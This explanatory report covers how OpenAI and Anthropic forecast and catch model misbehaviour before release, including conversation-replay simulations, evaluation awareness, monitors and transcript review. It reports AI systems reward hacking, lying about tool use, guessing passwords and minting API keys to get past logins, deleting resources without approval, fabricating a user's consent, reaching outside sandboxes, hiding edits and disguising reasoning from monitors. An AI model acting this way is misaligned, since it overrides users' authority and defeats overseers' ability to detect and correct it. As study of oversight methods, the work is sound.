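The method grew out of OpenAI's "production evaluations". Williams and colleagues took most of their categories of deceptive behaviour, with small changes, from *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, a December 2025 post by three of the same researchers. The system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 then included experimental estimates based on representative user conversations. The June study was the first thorough test of such estimates against real use.

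### What OpenAI tested

The study covers the "Thinking" versions of four models, which reason before they answer. It used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours, 11 of which concern disallowed or sensitive content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the others are forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

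To protect privacy, OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. Software removed account details and identifying information before the analysis, and the researchers published only totals and statistical comparisons. They also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employees' conversations and anything with a file attached from the analysis. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave with an accountant who uploads a spreadsheet, or with someone who turns off data sharing before asking about an illness.

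The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's deliberately difficult Challenging Prompts. The other assumed each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers filed their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main results use the April forecasts, which were not made entirely before the release. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they ran the simulation after the real results were available.

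### Did it predict which behaviours would increase?

The simulation and the difficult prompts can both be scored on nine kinds of disallowed content. With three new releases, that makes 27 predictions of whether a behaviour would become more or less common:

| Size of the real change | Simulation correct | Difficult prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
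| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

OpenAI emphasised the large changes when it announced the study, as did the news site The Decoder in *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. The simulation predicted 92% of these changes correctly, and the difficult prompts predicted 54%. But only 4 of the 13 large changes came with GPT-5.4, the only release for which the forecasts were blind. The simulation predicted all four correctly, and the difficult prompts predicted two. Across all nine kinds of content for GPT-5.4, each method got seven right.

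Extremism accounts for three of the difficult prompts' six misses on large changes. No model produced any extremist content on those prompts, so the scores were always tied at zero. In real use, extremist content rose with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose again with GPT-5.4. A test that every model passes can't predict such changes, so it is fair to count these as misses. Without extremism, though, the simulation's lead on large changes shrinks to 9 of 10 correct, against 7 of 10 for the difficult prompts.

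The simulation's only miss on a large change was the rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2, which the difficult prompts also failed to predict.

The simulation did hardly better than a coin toss on small changes, but a rise of 10% or 20% would rarely affect a release. Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more while a model was in use than between one release and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation.

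A more practical difficulty is that before release, a developer knows only how large a change the simulation predicts, not how large it will be. Based on the paper's rounded figures, the simulation predicted 12 changes by a factor of at least 1.5 and got the direction right in 10. That is probably a better guide than 92% to how far she should trust a worrying forecast.

### Was it better than assuming no change?

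Predicting a behaviour's rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 behaviours in each of three releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 responses, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The forecasts also correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), partly because some behaviours are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and anyone who knew the previous model's rates could have predicted a large gap.

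The previous model's rates are therefore the more demanding comparison. Six of the 20 behaviours show how mixed the results were for GPT-5.4 (all figures are per 100,000 responses):

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
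| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly the threefold rise in lying about tools, which includes inventing a tool's results. But emotional reliance, the category closest to the harm caused by GPT-4o's flattery, was three times as common as forecast.

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of cases they later counted. The simulation beat the old rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but did slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two kinds of forecast were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three.

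The score gives common behaviours more weight, so a few of them decided the result. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have done better than the old rate on average, and without lying about tools it would have done much worse. The researchers had also made a clerical error, entering GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made the old rate look like a worse forecast than it was. The p-value had been 0.20 with that error.

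These results don't show that the simulation is useless. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so forecasting no change worked unusually well this time, but that forecast can never predict an increase. Williams and colleagues add that the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. That comparison is tilted towards the simulation, though, because selecting those behaviours guarantees that the no-change forecast is wrong by at least that factor.

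The simulation also gave better estimates than the difficult prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of content (p = 0.047). To get rates from the difficult prompts, the researchers fitted a line through the results for three earlier models, which is very little data for a fit. They also corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmation.

### The calculator that looked like a search

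The largest error concerned calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. If a user asks for 17% of 2,340, for example, the model does the multiplication in its browser tool and then acts as if it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking. The answer may well be right, but the user might think the model looked it up in a source.

The real rate tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but the forecast for GPT-5.4 was so far below GPT-5.2's real rate that a developer who trusted it would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

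To find out why forecasts went wrong, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining error had to come from the test setup or from chance. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's responses to conversations from GPT-5.2, to isolate the effect of changes in what users asked. The setup caused most of the worst errors. If it had matched real use exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

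This is fairly good news for the method, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the responses with different software from the kind that serves real users, and they say they have since fixed this. But an error this large also makes the other forecasts harder to trust. If a forecast suddenly falls, the developer can't be sure whether the model has improved or the simulation has broken.

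Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the audit in step 3 can find something new. The audit would have caught it in a simulation of GPT-5.1, but this was a single, fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. An audit that catches a model's most frequent new fault might still miss one that is rarer or harder to recognise.

The same doubt applies to the successful prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misaligned behaviour above the detection threshold. If the audit cannot detect some kind of misbehaviour, it will miss that behaviour both before and after release, and the prediction will seem to have come true.

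The audit also looked only for misalignment, so it did not cover harmless verbal habits such as GPT-5.1's goblins. None of the 20 behaviours it tracked is specifically flattery. People could cover some of this gap by reading the replayed conversations. Each comes with both the old and new models' answers, so a developer already has the pairs it needs for a blind side-by-side comparison on real prompts. These conversations are private, and software that removes names can leave other revealing details, so the developer should keep the group of readers small and the sample modest.

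### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests will get reassuring results and then misbehave in real use. According to OpenAI, this awareness has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

Replayed conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, since real people wrote the prompts. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it to classify each as real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 99% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests. The traditional ones were recognisable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that it mistook for tests came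 from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

A second check looked for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. A monitor found this in the written reasoning of 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. In traditional evaluations, the share ranged from 0.8% for a set of difficult questions to 76% for tests of reward hacking.

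Both checks replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations through GPT-5.2. Before a real release, the new model has to continue conversations that an older model began, and it might notice that the earlier answers don't sound like its own. The study did not test this. The monitor also can't detect awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

The simulation even produced slightly less metagaming than real use. A commenter in the online discussion of Williams and colleagues' work suggests such gaps arise because models tend to suspect a test when something unexpected happens, such as a tool returning an error or a file changing since they last looked at it. The commenter thinks this is why awareness of being tested is lower in simulations that don't imitate tools.

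### Replaying the work of agents

Agent sessions are much harder to replay than chats. An agent may call tools hundreds of times, and what it does next depends on what those tools return. By the time of the replay, the files and websites it used will have changed. The developer also can't simply give an unreleased model access to live systems, because it might delete data that the test is meant to protect.

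OpenAI's answer is to have another model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to agents in Codex. The imitating model could see what the tools had returned in the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, and look up similar tool responses from other sessions. It also had read-only access to network services.

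The researchers then showed a judge, also a model, the real continuation of a task and a simulated one, and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator's instructions and the judge's in turn, and a stronger judge might have noticed more. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it picked the simulated one 42% to 43% of the time.

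OpenAI has since used this approach before two major releases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the simulation indicated GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When OpenAI monitored its employees' actual use of Sol, it saw increases of a similar size, which is an encouraging sign for the method. In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it deleted three others without asking.

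OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with Sol on 54,218 internal tasks. The monitor flagged serious misalignment in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to be due to chance. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

Two findings in the same document make Astra's improvement harder to interpret. First, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so differences between models, rather than the simulation, may explain part of their lower rate. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than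 Sol. Second, the monitor judges misalignment from a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Part of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor failed to detect.

### A public substitute for private conversations

People outside an AI company rarely have access to its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked at whether WildChat, a public dataset, could be used instead. WildChat's creators collected a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats published.

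Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That is surprisingly good for such old data. About two thirds of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

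Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although nobody had written the 2023 prompts to elicit it. The replays predicted much less accurately how often models would show the behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have completed a task. Sheahan and Carroll found that the errors for six such behaviours were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

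Outside testers usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error for the deceptive behaviours only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, presumably because it is hard to tell that a confident answer hides a doubt without seeing the reasoning.

Because WildChat is public, anyone can put the same conversations to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to look for any behaviour it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for finding serious misalignment, and the two methods ranked them in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why, and suggest that both methods may mostly be picking up common faults, such as making things up. They also warn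 that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Another judge, o3, gave nearly the same order, but it is also an OpenAI model. An outside group that repeats the comparison should use at least one judge from another company.

### Failures that old conversations cannot trigger

Old conversations only contain requests that made sense at the time. If a new model can control a user's bank account for the first time, nobody would have asked the old one to move money, so replaying its conversations won't reveal that the new one sends payments to the wrong person. People also change how they use a model once they find out what it can do, and elections or school holidays change what they ask about. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available, but that only helps with gradual changes. Before launching a new feature, a developer still needs people to write prompts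 for it and try it out.

The replay also stops after one response. A flattering model may do most of its harm over 20 messages, as each answer encourages the user to go a little further. In the replay, the earlier answers all come from the old model, so the new model has not yet encouraged the user. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the researchers' estimates. But those estimates cover only 20 behaviours, and a simulated user might not get carried away as a real one would. For failures too rare to appear in the sample, the developer needs the estimation methods described earlier or deliberate attempts to provoke them.

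### Forecasts need checking every time

In July 2026, OpenAI used the simulation to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ChatGPT. This time it compared the simulated Sol with a simulated GPT-5.5 rather than the real one. That way, if the setup makes a behaviour look half as common as it really is for both models, the ratio between their rates will still be right.

OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and that bad responses about mental health would fall by roughly the same proportion. It judged that the rise did not materially change the model's risk. It had tested each behaviour at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so about one in ten unchanged behaviours would seem to change by chance. The simulation showed no calculator hacking, and the audit found no new kind of misalignment.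 When OpenAI checked the setup by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

That check covers the setup but not the forecast. OpenAI had also made forecasts for GPT-5.5, which it should have been able to compare with real use by July. It reported that it could not do so fairly because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime, and promised to make this comparison a priority for later system cards.

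The omission is understandable but serious, because the method's main attraction is that anyone can check its forecasts after release. If OpenAI improves the simulation before every release and then sets aside the old forecasts, each new version will start without a track record. OpenAI could avoid this by saving the graders and sampling rules behind each published forecast and rerunning them after the release, even if it has since built better ones.

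## What do AI companies report doing before a release?

Anthropic publishes rough figures for how many transcripts its experts read before it releases a model. For each recent model, they read hundreds, perhaps thousands, and older Claude models summarised several hundred thousand more. Through this work, Anthropic found a serious mistake in training but missed several incidents that outside evaluators caught. OpenAI publishes more exact figures, but they mostly cover what software has read.

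### How much did people read?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers a single model in two forms. Fable has extra safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos has fewer and goes only to vetted partners. Most of the alignment assessment, which looks for deception, recklessness and similar behaviour, used Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September. With the card for Mythos Preview, an earlier model with a limited release, that makes three sets of figures:

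| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that experts read | Hundreds or thousands | Hundreds or thousands | Hundreds |
| Expert time for the whole assessment | Many hundreds of hours | Over a hundred hours | Many person-days |
| Transcripts generated for targeted tests | Tens or hundreds of thousands | Tens or hundreds of thousands | Tens of thousands |
| Sessions in the automated audit | 2,300 | About 2,900 | About 4,100 |

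In the automated audit, one model puts the new model through simulated scenarios and another scores what it does. The number of sessions has nearly doubled, but the other rows are too vague to show whether people are reading less, since "many person-days" could easily be more than a hundred hours.

If the experts spent all of 100 hours reading 1,000 transcripts of Mythos 5, they would have had six minutes for each, enough to read about 1,500 words. Agent transcripts are often much longer, and many of UK AISI's hacking transcripts exceeded 10,000 words. At 10,000 words each, the experts could have read only 150 transcripts in 100 hours. Unless they spent far more than 100 hours, they must have skimmed a lot or read mainly short transcripts. They presumably also spent some of the time designing tests.

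Anthropic says it sampled these transcripts "by a variety of means". If many came from searches for suspicious behaviour, they are a poor guide to how common a fault is. Even in a random sample of 1,000, a behaviour that occurs in 1 transcript in 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of appearing.

### Summaries of several hundred thousand transcripts

The most abundant evidence of how a new model behaves comes from its attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of its training. For Mythos 5, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand of these attempts from across much of the training. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 summarised the transcripts, condensing long ones in stages, and rated each summary for how surprising or concerning the behaviour was. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during the training.

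The same method had worked well for Mythos Preview, where Anthropic found that the model occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that gave it a shortcut. The model tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. A person reading 1,000 random episodes would have had a 39% chance of seeing an attempt and a 10% chance of seeing a success. A sample of 300,000 episodes would contain about 150 attempts.

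The most notable finding about Mythos 5 was that its reasoning became illegible when it worked for a long time on a few kinds of task. The worst was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model would start in ordinary language and drift into invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. Anthropic's published example is a string of card symbols, arrows and skulls joined by hyphens, which includes the German word "verdammt" ("damned") and ends in a long "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH". The model usually returned to normal language shortly before using a tool or answering a person, so someone who read only its answers would have had no hint of the problem.

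A reader would notice such text immediately but might not be able to tell what the model was planning. The published example looks like working notes on which cards block which others. The researchers saw no clear sign of unexpected, coherent goals in any of the training transcripts. Outside the puzzle, Mythos 5's reasoning was mostly just denser than that of earlier models, with rare passages that were almost completely illegible. In the automated audit, Mythos 5.1 scored better for legibility than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Claude Opus 5.

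The summaries also showed familiar faults. The model sometimes chose its answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. It also recovered solutions from a project's history, as the agents that cheated on SWE-bench Verified had.

Summaries keep what the model did but drop most of its wording, so they could easily miss a verbal habit like the goblins. The summarising models may also be too lenient. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. It is the first model to do so since Opus 4.7, one of the two models that summarised Mythos 5's training. Even a small bias like this is a good reason for people to keep reading some of the originals.

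### Training that rewarded guessing passwords

People reviewing transcripts during the training of Mythos 5.1 found a mistake in the training itself. Some tasks required the model to operate a computer through its graphical interface. In a small fraction of the training tasks, it faced a login screen without the password. This encouraged it to guess common credentials, such as "admin" and "admin123". In more extreme cases, it got past the login by creating new API keys, which give a program access to a service.

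Anthropic reports that a classifier often can't tell whether a model's unusual step on a simulated computer is a hack or a legitimate way to do the task. These computers are complicated and offer many unintended routes to a reward. If Anthropic blocks the command line, for example, a model might run code through the browser instead.

After seeing the behaviour, Anthropic built a test from tasks where it had not appeared during training. Every production Claude model tried to guess the login details in every attempt. In about 20% of attempts, Mythos 5.1 did something more serious to get around the restrictions. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour had spread well beyond the tasks that rewarded it. That seems likely, but because all the models did it, the test can't show how much of the behaviour came from those tasks.

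A broader audit then found that around half of the computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or left an accessible way to do it. Anthropic temporarily removed these environments from future training and added tasks that discourage hacking. This should help later models, but Mythos 5.1 had already trained on the faulty environments.

Anthropic also used a classifier to look for clear-cut cases in which a model used or searched for credentials that it shouldn't have. On a fixed set of older training environments, it flagged fewer than 0.01% of episodes for every model and none for Mythos 5.1, so anyone who saw only this result would have thought there was no problem. Over Mythos 5.1's full training mix, which included newer environments, the rate was 0.43%. The test with login screens gave 100%. These figures are compatible because a model has little reason to guess a password when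 nothing asks for one.

Anthropic had checked its training environments for ways to hack them before using the environments. It missed these hacks partly because the older models it tested with weren't capable enough to find them, and partly because it didn't recheck older environments after improving its checks. It now gives the checking models much more computing time, which lets weaker models find more of the hacks that stronger models later discover.

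This is the clearest published example of people finding an unexpected fault by reading transcripts before a release. Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts the reviewers had read when they noticed it, or whether a classifier had directed them to the relevant ones, so it is hard to estimate how much another company would need to read to catch something similar.

### A day of testing before wider internal use

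Anthropic's employees use new models long before customers do. They used to get a version as soon as the company judged it ready, based on evaluations run during training. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour review before employees got access, because the model was now capable enough that a misaligned version could do harm from inside the company's systems.

During those 24 hours, only a small group could use the model, and nobody could run it in agentic tools such as Claude Code. Staff from several teams ran about a dozen quick assessments at the same time. They reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training and replayed a week of real prompts that employees had given to coding agents. Security specialists tried to get it to steal model weights and cryptographic keys, and it refused.

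The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended wider internal use. It also found that the model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had not, or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. Anthropic notes that the model's competence made these behaviors harder to spot in transcripts, but they were still detectable.

The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, while employees were using the model and software was monitoring its actions. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of Mythos Preview. When a researcher asked one version to end a particular evaluation, it took down all similar evaluations for every user. In another case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then made sure the changes wouldn't appear in the project's history.

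Anthropic gives three reasons why the review missed such behaviour. Many of the worst actions were rare, and the automated auditor struggled to fake very long sessions. Anthropic also kept the group of testers small, so the model was given fewer kinds of task than in normal use. Finally, the short deadline encouraged staff to focus on the most blatant failures.

Anthropic found that early versions of the model tried to hide rule violations in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions, which is too rare for a larger team of readers to catch reliably. Ten people each reading one interaction a minute for the full 24 hours would have read 14,400 interactions, with at most a 13% chance of seeing an attempt.

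The review was only meant to decide whether employees could start using the model. The monitored use that followed was a much larger and more varied test, and it came before outside customers got the final version. Anthropic changed the training several times in response and believes these changes greatly improved the model. It planned to repeat the review for future models, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the process.

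### What pilot users noticed

Pilot users, some of them outside the company, try a model before release and give feedback. Those who tried Mythos 5 complained that it sometimes stopped complex tasks early for unclear reasons, and that its writing was dense and hard to follow. They also reported rare cases where it hallucinated a user's approval for a risky action. Anthropic said that none of these problems was entirely new.

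It adds that some of the reports didn't match the trends in its measurements, without saying which, but concludes that nothing in them seriously contradicted the overall results. The reports and the measurements could both be right about different things. If people give a more capable model longer tasks, for example, they may see it stop early more often even if it has become more persistent on tasks of any given length. Users may also remember one striking failure better than many uneventful successes. An average over simulated scenarios can miss a problem that occurs mainly in the kind of work pilot users do.

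A model can score better on average and still do something a user would reasonably report, such as deleting their work based on an approval they never gave. In the automated audit, Mythos 5.1 misrepresented its inputs, such as what a user had asked for, significantly less often than earlier models. But during internal use, Anthropic's monitoring detected Fable 5.1 trying to delete something that required the user's explicit approval. As evidence of approval, the model supplied a quotation beginning "Bypass limit for deletes please", which the user had never written.

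Pilot users seem particularly useful for judging style. People complained about dense, jargon-filled writing in early versions of Mythos Preview, and again in Mythos 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that testers found the new models communicated more clearly than earlier ones. A launch announcement is not neutral evidence, but this one suggests that the company was listening to these complaints.

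*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the system card for the 5.2 models, which again covers reward hacking in training and behaviour during pilot use. It also quotes the card's findings from a trial in which teams used Mythos 5.2 for difficult scientific work. The model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant. Noticing this takes someone who knows the research, and a count of correct answers would probably not reveal it.

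### What outside evaluators caught

Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 after a series of incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that the models had been told, falsely, that they were in a simulation, while a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators caught these incidents and its own internal evaluations did not. Partly because of the incidents, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

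A milder case came up while an outside partner was testing Fable 5.1. The model was working in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, but could send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model wrote code that retrieved files from outside the sandbox when compiled. Anthropic rated this as low severity because the model didn't hide what it was doing or change anything outside the test.

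The partner then searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same evaluation. Nobody had recognised the transcript showing this as important before the partner knew what to look for.

Anthropic's own readers would probably have missed this behaviour, even if it had occurred just as often in their tests. If it happens once in 3,000 trials, a random sample of 500 transcripts has about a 15% chance of including a case. To see it, Anthropic also needed a test in which the model could reach an outside compiler. An outside evaluator brings different tests as well as extra readers, and here the different test may have mattered more.

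### Would more reading have helped?

More reading might have revealed the password guessing sooner, since it was common wherever a login screen appeared, but it would have helped much less with failures in situations the tests rarely cover. Anthropic lists seven blind spots in its automated audit of Mythos 5.1. Simulated scenarios may not unfold as real ones would, and flaws in the sandboxes can reveal to the model that it is in a test. The audit includes few very long sessions or groups of agents, and it is mostly in English. It doesn't look for subtle changes in behaviour after a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic also wants more scenarios with impossible tasks, because a model that can't finish its work inside the sandbox sometimes looks for a way out of it.

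Groups of agents are hard to test because testers may not think of the situation that goes wrong. Several copies of Mythos 5 were working on maths problems when a fault placed some of them in the same folder, where they shared files and limits on their use of outside services. They began to kill each other's processes. Some disguised the names of their own processes or started decoys, and some adopted a "disguised vocabulary" because they wrongly believed that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords. Anthropic's monitoring found this in a real session. In its audit, a single investigator model usually plays all the other agents, which may not produce the same behaviour. A person who read only one agent's transcript might also miss part of what happened, because the process that killed that agent belonged to another one.

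Some of what a reader would want to know isn't in the text. Anthropic also uses white-box methods, which look for signs of particular thoughts in a model's internal activity. In about 29% of the transcripts from Mythos Preview's main behavioural tests, Anthropic found evidence that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. In one training episode, the model's internal activity suggested that it was working out how to hide certain actions from the grader, but its written reasoning did not mention this.

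White-box methods showed that Mythos 5 sometimes considered how a grader would judge its work, though it almost never wrote this down. Pilot users had also rightly complained that the model sometimes stopped early. In some sessions where this happened, its internal activity pointed to fatigue or a shortage of tokens as the reason. The model mentioned neither, so the users could not have found this explanation by reading more carefully.

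A person can see that a model has guessed a password or deleted a file even if the model didn't write down its reasoning. The bigger problem is a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test without saying so. Anthropic tried to measure this by altering Mythos 5's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested. Its behaviour didn't change dramatically, which suggests that this awareness was not hiding severe misbehaviour in the kinds of situation tested. But the company's different ways of measuring the awareness gave inconsistent results, so this finding is only moderately reassuring.

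Some models do write such thoughts down. At the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of its long coding sessions, even when there was no mention of one in the task. In training tasks related to alignment, where this would be more worrying, the rate was about 5% by the end of training. Written reasoning is therefore still worth reading, but a lack of such thoughts in it is weak evidence that a model isn't thinking about the test. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was better than most earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

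Before publishing its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft with the company's internal discussions. The model's review described the draft as accurate but noted that the list of blind spots omitted some known gaps, including thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of test sessions could characterise behaviours that rare, and called this an inherent limitation of behavioural testing.

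### What do companies have to disclose?

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to include open-ended testing in their evaluations of the most advanced models, partly to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic lists the code among the rules that its compliance framework covers.

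The code doesn't require people to read outputs in bulk, and a company could presumably meet much of this expectation with an automated investigator like Anthropic's. The code does call for signatories to send the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. Five outputs would have a 56% chance of including the shop model's flattering opening, which appears in 15% of its answers, but only about a 5% chance of including a fault that appears in 1%. The samples would be more useful to officials for understanding what an evaluation involved than for finding something new.

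Companies report their reading so differently that they are hard to compare. OpenAI gives exact figures for the reading that software did for GPT-6 Astra, but its accounts of the GPT-4o failure give no such figures for the spot checks. The Tamil model Agaram's developers counted the replies that people read, though their effort was much smaller. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's reporting is by comparing it with OpenAI's and Google's.

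A company could make its figures far more useful with little extra work by reporting how many transcripts people read in full, how many they skimmed, how many of these it picked at random, and how many problems the readers found that its software had missed. If experts read 400 random transcripts of Mythos 5.1 and found nothing new, outsiders could estimate roughly how common any missed problem might be. The description "hundreds of transcripts sampled by a variety of means" doesn't give them enough information to do this.
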